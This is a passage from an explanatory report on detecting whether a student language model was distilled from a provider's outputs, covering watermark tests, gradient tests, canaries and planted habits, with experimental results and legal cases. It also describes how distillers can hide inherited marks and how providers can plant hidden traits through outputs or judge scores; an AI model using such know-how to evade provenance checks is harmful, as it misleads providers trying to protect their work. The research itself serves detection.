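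Those averages are close enough to 0.5 that chance could explain the difference, although the researchers suspect a small remaining bias from shorter word sequences that recur inside the scored ones. But a few dozen runs on a single innocent student can only show that typical p-values are about right, not that an innocent model gets a p-value of 10⁻⁵ only once in 100,000 tests. That claim depends on a mathematical proof, which assumes that the hash behaves like true randomness and that no other dependence remains.

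*How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) warns that removing duplicates may not be enough, because language favours some word sequences over others. A provider draws its key once, and under an unlucky key the most common English phrases may be green slightly more often than they should be. Every model that uses those phrases will then score a little high, even if it was never trained on marked text. If a provider screens many models with the same key, the false positives would come in groups. *TextSeal* reports checking keys on unmarked text before use to guard against this.

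### Window length

The length of the watermark window makes an enormous difference to how well a student learns the mark. Sander and colleagues fine-tuned students entirely on marked continuations of English Wikipedia articles, then scored 30,000 tokens in a text-only test. The average p-values were:

| Watermark window | Green lists | Gumbel-max |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 10⁻⁴⁴ | 10⁻⁴⁷ |
| 2 tokens | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁸ |
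| 4 tokens | 0.04 | 0.002 |

In the teacher's own text, all six versions of the watermark were about equally easy to detect, with average p-values between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹ for 100 tokens. A provider that tests its watermark only on text would therefore not notice the difference.

Sander and colleagues give two reasons why longer windows make the watermark harder to detect. Each longer window recurs less often in the training text, so the student has fewer examples of it to learn from. There are also far more possible windows, so a smaller fraction of those in the test text will have appeared in the student's training. Scoring more tokens can compensate to some extent. If the excess of green tokens held steady, about six times as many tokens would lower the p-value from 0.04 to 10⁻⁵, but this estimate is for a student trained only on marked text.

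A provider that adopted SynthID-Text unchanged, with its four-token window, would get a watermark that works well on text but passes poorly into student models. Fernandez and colleagues found that very short windows cause a different problem, making the teacher model more likely to repeat itself, sometimes so badly that its answers are unusable.

### Training, language and later fine-tuning

The more closely a student fits its training text, the stronger its mark. Sander and colleagues measured this with students trained entirely on marked instructions, using the open-weight, unknown-text test on 10,000 tokens. Under the standard settings, the p-value was about 10⁻³². Raising the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) tenfold lowered it to 10⁻⁵⁸. In a comparison of training lengths, the p-value was 10⁻²¹ after one pass through the text and 10⁻³⁵ after four.

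The p-value was only 10⁻¹¹ with a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones. Using a 13-billion-parameter student instead of a 7-billion-parameter one hardly changed the result, and neither did using teachers of 13 and 65 billion parameters.

The provider also has to test in roughly the right language. When students trained on marked English text continued English Wikipedia articles, the test gave a p-value below 10⁻⁵⁰. In four other languages the evidence was weaker, with p-values from about 2 × 10⁻⁸ to 0.008, presumably because the texts shared few windows with the training data. A provider that doesn't know which language or subject to test can try several and pool the results with Fisher's method. The pooled p-value here was still below 10⁻⁵⁰.

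Later training weakens the mark. When the researchers took a student with a marked share of 10% and fine-tuned it again on human-written conversations, its average p-value in the open-weight, unknown-text test rose from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, which is still strong evidence. That fine-tuning was not meant to remove the mark. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, found that a developer can deliberately remove the inherited mark completely and still keep the benefit of distillation.

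### Marks in reasoning traces

The students in these experiments learned from short answers and encyclopedia text. Reasoning traces leave less room for a mark, but in the *TextSeal* distillation experiment mentioned earlier, marks from three schemes still passed from the teacher's traces to a 3-billion-parameter student.

The researchers had the teacher write traces for 5,000 mathematics problems that the student could not yet solve, once with each watermarking scheme and once without a watermark. They kept only complete traces with a correct answer and no long repetitions, which left between 1,991 and 2,408 per version, and trained a student on each set for three passes. All three watermarks used a three-token window. The researchers tested the students in reading mode, scoring 1.4 to 2.2 million tokens per student.

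| Watermark | Student's p-value |
|---|---|
| *TextSeal* | 10⁻³⁵·⁸ |
| Gumbel-max | 10⁻²⁴·⁸ |
| SynthID-Text | 10⁻¹³·⁵ |

These figures aren't a fair comparison of the schemes. More *TextSeal* traces than Gumbel-max traces survived the quality check, the Gumbel-max traces were shorter, and only *TextSeal*'s test gave extra weight to positions where the model had more choice. When the researchers trained every student on the same number of traces, Gumbel-max left the strongest mark. The results table lists no p-value for the student trained on unmarked traces, which would have been a useful check for false positives.

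The inherited mark is very faint. Under Gumbel-max, the student's p-value of 10⁻²⁴·⁸ implies that its tokens scored, on average, less than 1% higher than those of unmarked text. With SynthID-Text, more than a million of the student's predictions together gave slightly weaker evidence than a single trace from the teacher gave on average.

The main limitation is that the researchers ran the test on the training traces themselves. They had the student's weights and the exact text it had learned from, which is the easiest of the four cases, and a provider may have neither. The earlier result with partly relevant logs suggests that a provider could test a much larger pool of outputs and still find the mark, but that experiment used a shorter window and ordinary instructions. *TextSeal* reports no result for reasoning traces that the student had not seen.

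If the provider has the student's training traces and weights, it can usually still detect the mark after further training that wasn't meant to remove it. Chang and colleagues trained distilled students further on unmarked text and then ran the same kind of open-weight test, with a three-token window. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the test still detected 73% of the students retrained on general reasoning and 97% of those retrained on mathematics in several languages. The researchers call the test idealized because it requires the student's own training traces.

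### The text-only test on reasoning models

Chang and colleagues also ran the largest trial of Sander's text-only test, to compare it with their own gradient-based method. For each of three window lengths, they trained 1,200 students, 50 from each of 24 base models, on 1,900 fully marked mathematics traces. They scored about a million tokens from every student, without using the training traces. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the test detected 29% of the students when the window was one token long, 12% when it was two and 1.3% when it was three.

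This is much worse than the original results would suggest, given that every trace carried the mark, probably partly because worked mathematics leaves little choice of wording. Chang and colleagues also fine-tuned by training added weights, a method that needs less compute and had already produced a weaker mark in Sander's experiments.

The test's success also depended on the teacher. With a three-token window, it detected 64% of the students of Llama-3.1-8B and 42% of the students of QwQ-32B, but only 2% of the students of gpt-oss-120B, although all had trained on their traces for eight passes. Chang and colleagues link this to how often each student repeats the same windows. For one student model and a one-token window, lowering the temperature at which the teacher wrote the traces from 1 to 0.7 reduced the detection rate from 26% to 2%. A developer who lowers the temperature just to get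 more reliable answers could therefore defeat this test without knowing that the text was watermarked.

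## What can be detected when only the suspect's text is visible?

The token test from the previous section loses most of its power when the watermark window is long or the teacher writes at a low temperature. Chang and colleagues therefore developed WM-Basin, a test that calculates how training on the suspect's answers would change another model and compares this with the change that training on the teacher's marked text would cause.

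### A direction in the weights

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, and the list of changes, one per weight, forms a vector. Chang and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model twice with the same settings, once on a teacher's marked traces and once on unmarked traces for the same problems. They call the vector from the unmarked training the task direction. They then took the vector from the marked training and subtracted the part that lay along the task direction. They attribute the remainder to the watermark and call it the watermark direction.

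They shifted the marked student's weights along each direction and ran the open-weight test at every point. The signal disappeared within a few small steps along the watermark direction but remained detectable over a much longer distance along the task direction. They call the long, narrow region where the signal remains detectable a watermark basin, and suggest that ordinary further training moves a student along it without moving it outside.

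This map covers one student and one key. The difference left after the subtraction also can't be due to the watermark alone, since the two sets of traces differ in wording too, and even two sets of unmarked traces would produce slightly different students. The text-only test, which compares the real key with others, gives better evidence that the direction is specific to the key.

### From text to gradients

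A provider that can't see the suspect's weights can use a small model of its own, called the probe. For any question and answer, it can calculate a gradient, which is the list of changes to the probe's weights that would make the answer slightly more likely. If a student has inherited a faint preference for the tokens that the key favours, the gradients from its answers should be slightly similar in direction to those from the teacher's marked text.

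The full test has five steps:

1. The provider chooses a subject in which the suspect seems to compete with its teacher, such as mathematics. It briefly trains the probe on about 450 unmarked teacher traces on that subject, then leaves the probe unchanged.
2. The teacher answers 512 questions with the real key, and answers them again with each of 999 decoy keys, which the provider draws in the same way but never uses to mark text for customers. Averaging the gradients for each key gives 1,000 reference directions.
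3. The provider puts 1,900 other questions to the suspect and averages the gradients of the first 512 tokens of each answer.
4. It collects answers from 43 public models that never trained on marked text, finds the 100 directions in which their gradients vary most, and removes those directions from the suspect's gradient and from all the references.
5. It measures the angle between what remains of the suspect's gradient and what remains of each reference, and ranks the keys by how closely they match.

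To keep this manageable, the provider first shrinks every gradient to 8,192 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves the angles.

The fourth step matters because features the texts share, such as their subject and answer format, dominate all these gradients. These features hide the small differences between keys and make some keys match almost everything. Without this step, at a nominal false-positive rate of 5%, the typical key flagged none of the text from innocent models, but the worst one in twenty keys flagged at least 38% of it. With a one-token window, removing the shared directions also raised the share of distilled students detected at that threshold from 70% to 92%.

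The probe doesn't have to be related to the suspect. In most of the experiments, the probe was Qwen2.5-3B, the model the students started from, which might have helped. But when Chang and colleagues tried three Llama probes on the same students, those probes detected 67–72% with a three-token window and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 89% for the default probe. The worst of the ten probes, which had a much smaller vocabulary, detected 34%.

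### How the ranking becomes a p-value

With M decoy keys, the p-value is:

p = (1 + number of decoys scoring at least as high as the real key) / (M + 1)

If four of 999 decoys score at least as high as the real key, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005. If none does, p is 1/1,000. It can't go lower, even if the real key matches the suspect far better than every decoy, because a key drawn at random would still have a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring highest. One comparison had only 991 keys in total, so its smallest possible p-value was 1/991, just over 0.1%. Chang and colleagues therefore report no detection rate at the 0.1% level for that comparison.

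A provider that wanted a p-value of 10⁻⁵, as in the earlier token tests, would need 99,999 decoys. Each reference direction takes about 27 minutes on one graphics processor, so 1,000 keys take about 450 hours and 100,000 keys would take about 45,000 hours. The provider can reuse the references for every suspect as long as the teacher, the probe and the subject stay the same. Each further suspect takes less than two hours of processing, plus the cost of its answers.

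The ranking relies on the same reasoning as the publisher's random nine-digit number. If the suspect was never exposed to text marked with the real key, that key is equally likely to appear at any position in the ranking.

However, the guarantee is an average over all the keys the provider might have drawn, so here too an unlucky key can flag innocent models more often than the nominal rate. Chang and colleagues checked each of their 1,000 keys on 129 samples of text from innocent models. At a nominal rate of 5%, the typical key flagged 4.3% of the samples, but one key in ten flagged at least 9.9% and the worst flagged 23–26%, depending on the window. If every key had a true rate of 5%, the worst of 1,000 would exceed 13.5% only about one time in twenty, so some keys do have higher true rates. A provider can check its key for a high rate by testing it on innocent models first, but 129 samples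 are far too few to confirm a rate of 0.1%.

The innocent models in that check were ordinary public models. A harder case is a student trained on the same teacher's unmarked text, because it has picked up the teacher's style without the mark. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tested such students with a different watermark, which the owner builds into the model itself. The test flagged them slightly more often than the intended 1% of the time, and the paper recommends including them when setting the threshold. Chang and colleagues trained 50 students on unmarked traces and flagged none of them, but with a sample that small, the true false-positive rate could still be up to about 6%.

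### Results on 1,200 students

The main trial used the same students as the previous section's large trial of the token test, with 1,200 students for each window length. Their 24 base models had between 135 million and 8.2 billion parameters. The table shows the share of students that each test detected.

| Watermark window | Gradient test, 5% false positives | Token test, 5% false positives | Gradient test, 0.1% false positives | Token test, 0.1% false positives |
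|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 92% | 71% | 79% | 29% |
| 2 tokens | 86% | 52% | 66% | 12% |
| 3 tokens | 80% | 20% | 45% | 1.3% |

Both tests use the same answers, so the gradient test extracts more evidence from them. The comparison is slightly unfair to the token test, which has a stronger version that gives more weight to positions where the teacher had more choice. In a smaller trial with Gumbel-max and a one-token window, the stronger version raised the token test's detection rate from 28% to 62% at the 0.1% level, while the gradient test detected all 50 students. With a three-token window, the stronger version reached only 6%, and the gradient test again detected all 50.

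The gradient test mostly missed students that had failed to learn mathematics. The smallest base models solved only 1–2% of the GSM8K problems after distillation, and the test detected 2–7% of these models with a one-token window. But students built on Qwen3-8B-Base solved 87% of the problems, and the test detected only 24% of these students with a three-token window. Chang and colleagues therefore overstate their results when they conclude that a developer can escape detection only by giving up the ability it wanted.

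Students built on Gemma-2-2B showed the opposite of the overall pattern. With a one-token window, the token test detected 88% of them and the gradient test 7%. A provider could run both tests on the same answers if it set a stricter threshold for each, since two tests give two chances of a false positive.

Detection also depends on the teacher and the watermark. With a three-token window, the gradient test detected every student of Llama-3.1-8B at the 0.1% level, but only 30% of the students of gpt-oss-120B, the largest teacher. When the researchers varied the watermark instead, the test detected 78% of students whose teacher used SynthID-Text and 34% of those whose teacher used green lists.

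The SynthID-Text result is the most relevant to Gemini and Claude. But Chang and colleagues tested windows of at most three tokens, while Dathathri and colleagues used four. Anthropic says only that Claude's mark depends on the key and "a few words that come before". If Claude's mark uses a window of four or more tokens, the detection rate could be well below 78%.

### Temperature

The provider may not know what temperature the developer used when collecting the teacher's answers. Chang and colleagues kept their reference directions at a temperature of 1 and trained students on traces written at lower ones. At the 0.1% level, the gradient test detected:

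| Temperature of the traces | 1-token window | 2-token window | 3-token window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 98% | 88% |
| 0.7 | 100% | 88% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 40% | 22% |

Temperature hardly affects detection with a one-token window. With a three-token window, a developer who samples at temperature 0.5 usually escapes detection, though much less often than with the token test, which detected none of these students.

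### When only part of the training text is marked

All of these students trained only on marked traces. The researchers also trained students on a mix of marked and unmarked traces from the same teacher. With a three-token window and a false-positive rate of 1%, the gradient test did no better than chance when 10% or less of the 1,900 traces were marked. It detected more than 90% of the students once the marked share reached 75%.

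How the developer trains the student matters about as much. Chang and colleagues trained a set of added weights and set its rank, the number that controls its size, to 512. With a rank of 16, which *WoE Wrote It?* describes as part of a standard recipe, detection at the 1% level fell from 100% to 16%. Training for one pass instead of three lowered detection less, to 78%.

These trials used only a three-token window. With a shorter one, detection might still work when a smaller share of the training text is marked or the added weights have a lower rank. The headline results are for a student trained only on one teacher's marked text, with an unusually large set of added weights.

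### Asking about the wrong subject

Detection also depends on how closely the provider's questions match the student's training data. Chang and colleagues took 100 students distilled on mathematics problems from the OpenR1-Math collection and tested them on five kinds of question, rebuilding the probe and the references each time. With a one-token window and a false-positive rate of 5%, the gradient test detected every student on new problems from the same collection and 91% on MATH, another set of difficult problems. It detected only 29% on the school mathematics of GSM8K, 12% on code and 11% on ordinary chat. The last two rates are not far above the 5% expected by chance, and at a false-positive rate of 0.1% the test detected no students on either code or chat.

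The GSM8K result suggests that the provider's questions must resemble the training problems fairly closely, in difficulty or style as well as in topic, so using just any mathematics questions may not be enough.

The system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's question) may also affect detection. In the main trial, the provider gave the suspect the same system prompt that the developer had used in training, which a real provider wouldn't usually know. With a neutral prompt and a three-token window, the gradient test detected 45% of students at the 0.1% level on new OpenR1-Math problems. It detected 80–88% in similar groups tested with the training prompt. Chang and colleagues correctly say that a new prompt does not by itself prevent detection, but it seems to reduce detections by about half at the threshold a provider would want before accusing anyone.

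Other text-only tests have the same difficulty. In *Can Watermarks Be Used to Detect Large Language Model Intellectual Property Infringement*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on code answers that carried a green-list watermark with a one-token window. On new coding questions, the model's answers contained 5.1 standard deviations more green tokens than expected. On general questions, the excess was only 1.2 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

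A watermark with no window, which uses the same green list for every token, held up much better, with its excess falling from 25 standard deviations to 11. But a fixed list makes unlucky keys, and so false positives, more common. Zhao and colleagues deal with this by measuring how often unmarked models pick green tokens and adjusting the threshold to match. They also use those models to choose general questions that draw varied answers. Their method distinguished distilled models from innocent ones with over 90% accuracy. That could be useful for deciding whom to investigate, but it is far from a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

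### What happens after distillation

A developer rarely releases a student straight after distillation. It may compress the model to make it cheaper to run, or train it further. Chang and colleagues tried both on their distilled students and ran the gradient test again, with these results:

| Change to the student | 1 token, 5% false positives | 1 token, 0.1% false positives | 3 tokens, 5% false positives | 3 tokens, 0.1% false positives |
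|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Storing each weight in 8 bits | 100% | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Removing the smallest 10% of weights | 100% | 100% | 99% | 77% |
| Reinforcement learning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50–53% |
| Fine-tuning on multilingual mathematics | 33% | 3% | 21% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning on code and science | 3% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

The two kinds of compression that left the student usable lowered the detection rate by at most three percentage points, even at the strictest threshold. Heavier compression hid the mark from many tests but also damaged the student. Storing the weights in 4 bits with a simple method cut detection to 10% (with a three-token window at the 0.1% level) and lowered the student's GSM8K score from about 71% to 45%.

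Reinforcement learning rewards a model for answers that pass a check, such as a correct solution, instead of giving it text to imitate. The researchers tried it on school mathematics, logic puzzles and following instructions. It did not reduce detection at the 5% level. With a three-token window at the 0.1% level, detection fell to about half, although each group had at most 20 students, so the size of the loss is uncertain. The training was also very light, moving the weights less than a tenth as far as the further fine-tuning did, so the result is weak evidence about the long reinforcement runs that commercial models go through.

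Further fine-tuning on unmarked text made the gradient test nearly useless. The code and science set had only 1,900 traces, and two passes through it reduced detection to chance. The fine-tuning that removed the visible mark also slightly improved the students' GSM8K scores. The token test retained more power. With a one-token window at the 5% level, it still detected 39% of the students fine-tuned on code and science and 63% of those fine-tuned on multilingual mathematics.

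Chang and colleagues explain this by saying that the student's writing changes while the mark stays in its weights. Their evidence is the idealized open-weight test from the previous section, which still detected most of these students from their own training traces. On new questions, its detection rate fell by 41 to 87 percentage points. In an appendix, they acknowledge that the result on training traces shows that the student still retains those traces, not that the watermark survives in the weights. This weakens the idea of a basin that further training can't easily leave, at least for a provider without the training text.

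Rewriting the teacher's traces before training can also hide the mark from text-only tests. It did not make the students worse at mathematics. Most students were still detectable at the 5% level after light rewriting, but both the gradient test and the token test failed after heavier rewriting.

### Suspects behind an API and suspects with published weights

If the provider can only reach the suspect through an API, and its key ranks first among 1,000, the result is worth taking seriously, provided that the key doesn't also rank unusually high on models that weren't trained on the marked text. Failing to find the watermark is only weak evidence that the suspect wasn't trained on that text. The watermark may be undetectable because the developer used the marked text for a different subject from the one tested, mixed it with text from elsewhere, or trained the student further for ordinary reasons.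 All three are likely in a commercial model, which typically learns many subjects from many sources in several stages.

The API may also hide the text that the test needs. In Chang and colleagues' trials, the student models wrote several thousand tokens per answer on average, and the test scored the first 512. Those tokens were mostly step-by-step working, which many services hide. The trials did not include suspects that reveal only their final answers, which are shorter and probably leave less room for a mark.

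Published weights give the provider more options. If it has logs of outputs that the developer probably used, it can run the open-weight test on those. Otherwise it has to use fresh text from the teacher, and Chang and colleagues' results suggest that further fine-tuning can then hide most of the signal. This may depend on how the student was trained. Sander and colleagues still found strong evidence with fresh text after a second fine-tuning, in a student whose developer had adjusted all of its weights.

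In either case, the provider has to make the most important choice, the window length, before anyone copies its outputs. A one-token window gave the best results in all of these trials that compared window lengths on the same kind of student, but a provider that marks text mainly to comply with the EU rules has little reason to use a window that short.

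## Can a provider plant particular outputs and look for them later?

Each token of watermarked text carries so little evidence that a test may need hundreds of thousands of tokens, and ordinary further training can hide the watermark. A canary output concentrates the evidence in a single output that a model would not be expected to produce unless it had been trained on the provider's text. Internet companies have set similar traps for each other, and two cases show how much such a trap can prove.

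### Google's nonsense searches

In 2010, Google's engineers noticed that Bing, Microsoft's search engine, returned surprisingly good results for rare misspellings. When someone searched for "torsoraphy", Google corrected the word to "tarsorrhaphy", a medical procedure, and listed the procedure's Wikipedia page first. Bing listed the same page first without correcting the spelling. By October, the two search engines' top ten results also overlapped more than before. These similarities were suspicious but could have had an innocent explanation, as when two chatbots sound alike.

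Google therefore planted results for about 100 made-up queries, such as "hiybbprqag", according to Search Engine Land's *Google: Bing Is Cheating, Copying Our Search Results*. It wrote code that put an unrelated page at the top of its results for each query. Until then, neither Google nor Bing had found more than a few poor matches for any of them. On 17 December, about 20 engineers began searching for these queries at home and clicking on the top results. They used Internet Explorer with the Bing toolbar and Suggested Sites switched on, both of which send browsing data to Microsoft. Planted results had begun to appear on Bing by 31 December, for seven to nine of the queries in all.

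Even a few matches are strong evidence, because an unrelated page should almost never come up for a nonsense word by chance. More than 90% of the traps produced no match, but this hardly weakens the result.

Microsoft did not dispute the matches. Stefan Weitz, a Bing director, told Search Engine Land that Bing uses many signals, including click data from opt-in programs such as the toolbar. He said the experiment looked like a hack to manipulate those signals. *Microsoft Bing VP Denies Copying Google Search Results* (Boulton, 2011) reports that his colleague Harry Shum denied that Microsoft had set up Bing to copy Google.

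Both companies' accounts fit the evidence. Information had clearly passed from Google's results to Bing, but it could have come through the engineers' own clicks. The experiment could not settle whether learning from such clicks counts as copying. Google's Amit Singhal called the practice cheating but hesitated to call it illegal. Google said it would remove the code, and the dispute never went to court.

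### Reddit's test post

In October 2025, the discussion site Reddit sued Perplexity, which runs an AI "answer engine", and three companies that sell tools for collecting web pages in bulk. Reddit's *Complaint* (2025) describes a test post that only Google's search crawler could reach, and alleges that Perplexity's answers contained the post's contents within hours. Reddit compares the post to a marked banknote and argues that the text can only have come from Google's results pages, which it says the defendants had no permission to collect. If the post could not be reached any other way, this trap reveals more than Google's did, because it also shows how the text reached Perplexity.

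It provides no evidence about training, however. Reddit itself says that Perplexity stores the pages it collects in a database and uses another company's language model to write answers from them. Perplexity replied publicly that it "doesn't train foundation models", according to Banner Witcoff's *Reddit Sues Perplexity Alleging Illegal Scraping of Google Excerpts* (2025). In court it argued that merely buying scraped data creates no liability, and that too many steps separated it from the alleged misconduct, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Perplexity Blasts Reddit’s ‘Daisy Chain’ Site-Scraping Claims* (2026).

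In July 2026, the judge allowed most of Reddit's claims under US copyright law's ban on bypassing access controls to go ahead (MLex, *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI*, 2026). He dismissed the claims of unfair competition and unjust enrichment. At this stage the court asks only whether the allegations are plausible and would amount to a violation if true. The judge found them plausible (Loeb & Loeb, *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC*, 2026). He did not have to decide whether the test post proves what Reddit says it does. The case continues, and by September Reddit faced antitrust counterclaims over its deal with Google (Rijo, *Reddit faces antitrust counterclaims over $60m Google-only crawler deal*, 2026).

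A provider looking for distillation could easily mistake retrieval for training. If the suspect model can search the web, it may repeat a canary it has just read on a page where a customer posted the teacher's answer. The provider can rule this out only by testing the suspect with web search switched off.

### Measuring how well a model remembers a canary

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2019) introduced a standard way to test for canaries in language models in *The Secret Sharer*. They wanted to know how readily a model memorises private details, such as credit card numbers, that happen to be in its training text. They added a sentence such as "The random number is", followed by nine random digits, to the training text. After training, they ranked the planted number against all the others that could have stood in its place, by the probability the model gave each one. They called the resulting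 measure exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank of the planted one)

Nine digits give a billion possible numbers, and log₂ of a billion is about 29.9. If the planted number ranks 1,000th, its exposure is 29.9 − 10.0, or 19.9. If it ranks first, its exposure is 29.9, the highest possible value. If it ranks in the middle, as it typically would in a model that never saw it, its exposure is 1.

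The p-value is 2 to the power of minus the exposure, because a model that wasn't trained on the planted text is equally likely to put a randomly drawn number at any rank, as in Zhang and colleagues' example of the publisher. An exposure of 19.9 therefore gives a p-value of about one in a million. If a billion comparisons are impractical, the provider can rank the planted number among a random sample of alternatives, as Chang and colleagues rank a real key among decoy keys.

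A canary can give good evidence even if the model never writes it. Carlini and colleagues tested Smart Compose, Google's model for suggesting how to finish sentences in emails. A canary that appeared 10,000 times in the model's training text reached an exposure of only about 10. That corresponds to a p-value of about 1 in 1,000, but the model was still very unlikely to write the canary. A provider could have detected it from the model's token probabilities, but probably not from the model's text alone.

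When a text-only test succeeds, the evidence can be extremely strong. The provider gives the suspected model the words that preceded the planted nine-digit number and checks whether it continues with that number. If the provider allows 20 attempts, a model that wasn't trained on the provider's text has at most a 20-in-a-billion chance of producing the number.

### How often a canary has to appear

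The difficulty is getting the suspect model to memorize the canary. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) tested this for traps set by authors rather than AI companies. The researchers inserted made-up sequences into books and trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on a large collection of text that included those books. Medium-length sequences were undetectable even after 100 repetitions. Sequences of 100 tokens that appeared 1,000 times gave an AUC of 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5, so this is clearly better than chance, but it is far too weak to support an accusation based on a single trap.

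*Proving Membership in LLM Pretraining Data via Data Watermarks* (Wei, Wang and Jia, 2024) describes a way to mark a collection of documents. An author adds the same random sequence to each document before publishing it, then compares how well a model predicts that sequence with how well it predicts others drawn in the same way. As with exposure, the comparison limits the false-positive rate. The researchers tested the idea on BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, by looking for hashes (long strings of seemingly random characters) that were already in its training data. They could reliably detect hashes that occurred at least 90 times.

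Later work made the planted text less conspicuous. Developers often delete repeated passages before training, which would remove an ordinary trap. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) varied the copies instead. Replacing four tokens in each copy lowered the AUC only from 0.90 to 0.87 in a fine-tuned model. In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) planted passages about an invented subject. The passages can be worded differently, and their author can later test a model by asking it about the subject, without needing token probabilities.

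Most of these experiments concern pretraining, in which a few hundred copies of a canary are mixed into an enormous amount of other text. A student's fine-tuning set is usually much smaller, and its developer may train on it several times. Both make a canary easier to memorize. Even so, a single copy may have no effect, as with the sandwich metaphor in Fortier and colleagues' experiment.

### A signature in the reasoning traces

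*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* tests a canary designed to detect distillation. The teacher, a 7-billion-parameter model, solves a problem as usual. A larger model then rewrites the reasoning trace, with instructions to keep every logical step and the final answer and to add a short equation, such as "x137 = 666", somewhere inconspicuous. The provider later gives a suspect model the left-hand side of the equation and checks whether it supplies the right-hand side.

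The researchers added the equation to 10% of the traces for GSM8K problems. Judging by the size of that training set, this was about 500 traces, and the students trained on them four times. The researchers then tested each student 100 times with 5 prompts and 100 times with 20 prompts, and ran the same tests on models they had not distilled from the teacher.

| Student | Detection with 5 prompts | Detection with 20 prompts | False alarms with 20 prompts |
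|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55% | 99% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98% | 100% | 0% |

The paper describes this as detection with essentially no false alarms, but its false-alarm rate comes from questioning the same few innocent models repeatedly. That shows how consistent those models are, but gives little evidence of how often another innocent model would give the planted answer. The 2% for Llama-3.1-8B may be due to 666 being a famous number, which a model could well guess when it has to complete a meaningless equation.

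A random nine-digit number as the right-hand side would solve this problem for any innocent model. The choice of question matters for the same reason. Another signature in the paper is the answer "Yes" to a question about whether the model was distilled from watermarked outputs. Most students learned it, but an innocent model could easily give the same answer, so it would be very poor evidence.

The paper also compares its signature with a green-list watermark, which went undetected in both Llama students and reached 88% detection in the Qwen student with 20 prompts. The comparison favours the signature because tests for an inherited watermark normally score far more text than 20 prompts can produce. But it shows how few queries a canary needs, which is useful when a suspect model's developer limits or monitors access.

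The signature remained detectable when the researchers filtered or paraphrased the traces before training, and both steps made the students worse at mathematics. The signature is part of the text's meaning, which paraphrasing preserves, whereas a text watermark depends on the exact words. But the researchers assumed that the developer did not know what the signature looked like. They also tested the students straight after distillation, so it is unclear whether the signature would survive the further training that commercial models go through.

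### A habit of asking questions

A provider can also plant a habit. In *Asking Back* (2026), Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues gave a 70-billion-parameter teacher model a hidden instruction to end its answers with a question about the user's purpose or situation. They collected its answers to about 3,000 prompts and fine-tuned small student models from three model families on them for a single pass. Another model then judged whether each student's answers to 561 new prompts contained such a question, and its judgments agreed well with those of human judges on a sample.

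The teacher had the instruction for every prompt in one version and for about a fifth of them in another. It didn't always follow the instruction, so it asked a question in 91% of its answers in the first version and 18% in the second. The table shows how often the students asked one.

| Student | Trained on ordinary answers | Teacher asked in 91% of answers | Teacher asked in 18% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
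| Gemma (1 billion parameters) | 0.0% | 80.9% | 15.5% |
| OLMo (1 billion) | 0.7% | 73.6% | 32.0% |
| Qwen (0.8 billion) | 1.7% | 41.1% | 16.0% |

In the second version, the researchers picked the prompts arbitrarily, so the students had no pattern to learn except the overall rate of questions. Two students came close to that rate, but OLMo produced questions nearly twice as often as its teacher. Yang and colleagues offer only a tentative explanation for OLMo's higher rate.

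A subtler habit also passed to the students, though more weakly. The teacher included advice such as "in practice, this works best when" in about a fifth of its answers. The students did so in 7–12% of theirs, four to eight times as often as students trained on ordinary answers.

Users seemed not to mind the habits. Twenty people talked with the teacher with and without them, and their average ratings differed by at most 0.22 points on a five-point scale. With so few participants, a small loss of quality could have gone unnoticed.

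A habit like this is weak evidence against a particular company. The students in the last two columns stand out because they started from models with no training as assistants and learned from a teacher that otherwise almost never asked questions. Many commercial chatbots already end their answers with a question. To interpret a rate of 16% in such a chatbot, the provider would have to know how often the chatbot would have asked questions without the teacher's text. Zhang and colleagues' objection to tests on unmarked text also applies here, because the provider chose the habit instead of drawing it at random from many alternatives.

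### Marks carried by scores alone

Some developers use a stronger model as a judge instead of copying its answers. The student model writes several answers to each question, the stronger model scores each one, and reinforcement learning makes the student more likely to write answers like those that scored well. Because the student never sees the stronger model's text, it has no text watermark or planted sentence to inherit.

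*Radioactive Feedback* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the scores themselves can carry a mark. The provider chooses several features of an answer that each have two equally acceptable forms. Some are superficial, such as single or double quotation marks, or "So" or "Therefore" before the conclusion. Others are ways of solving a problem, such as building a program from the top down or from the bottom up. For each feature, the provider secretly registers one form as preferred.

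The judge first scores an answer from 0 to 100 as usual. If the answer gets at least 60, the judge adds five points for the preferred form or subtracts five for the other. Two equally good answers can therefore end up ten points apart. Training compares answers to the same question, so over many questions this advantage pushes the student towards the preferred forms. An answer that is more than ten points better than another still ranks above it, which limits the harm to the student's abilities.

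When the researchers marked one feature at a time, students used the preferred form 6–65 percentage points more often than students trained on honest scores. With four features at once, the average increase was 8–15 points across nine pairings of student and judge, including some with GPT-6 Astra as the judge. The students' math and coding performance hardly changed.

To test a suspect model, the provider asks it new questions and scores each answer +1 if it is correct and in the preferred form, −1 if it is correct and in the other form, and 0 otherwise. The provider then compares the average score with those of 100 innocent models from the same family. All eight marked models tested scored higher than all 100 innocent models, which gives each a p-value of 1/101. None of 40 innocent models from other families reached the threshold, though with 40 models the true false-positive rate could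 still be as high as about 7%.

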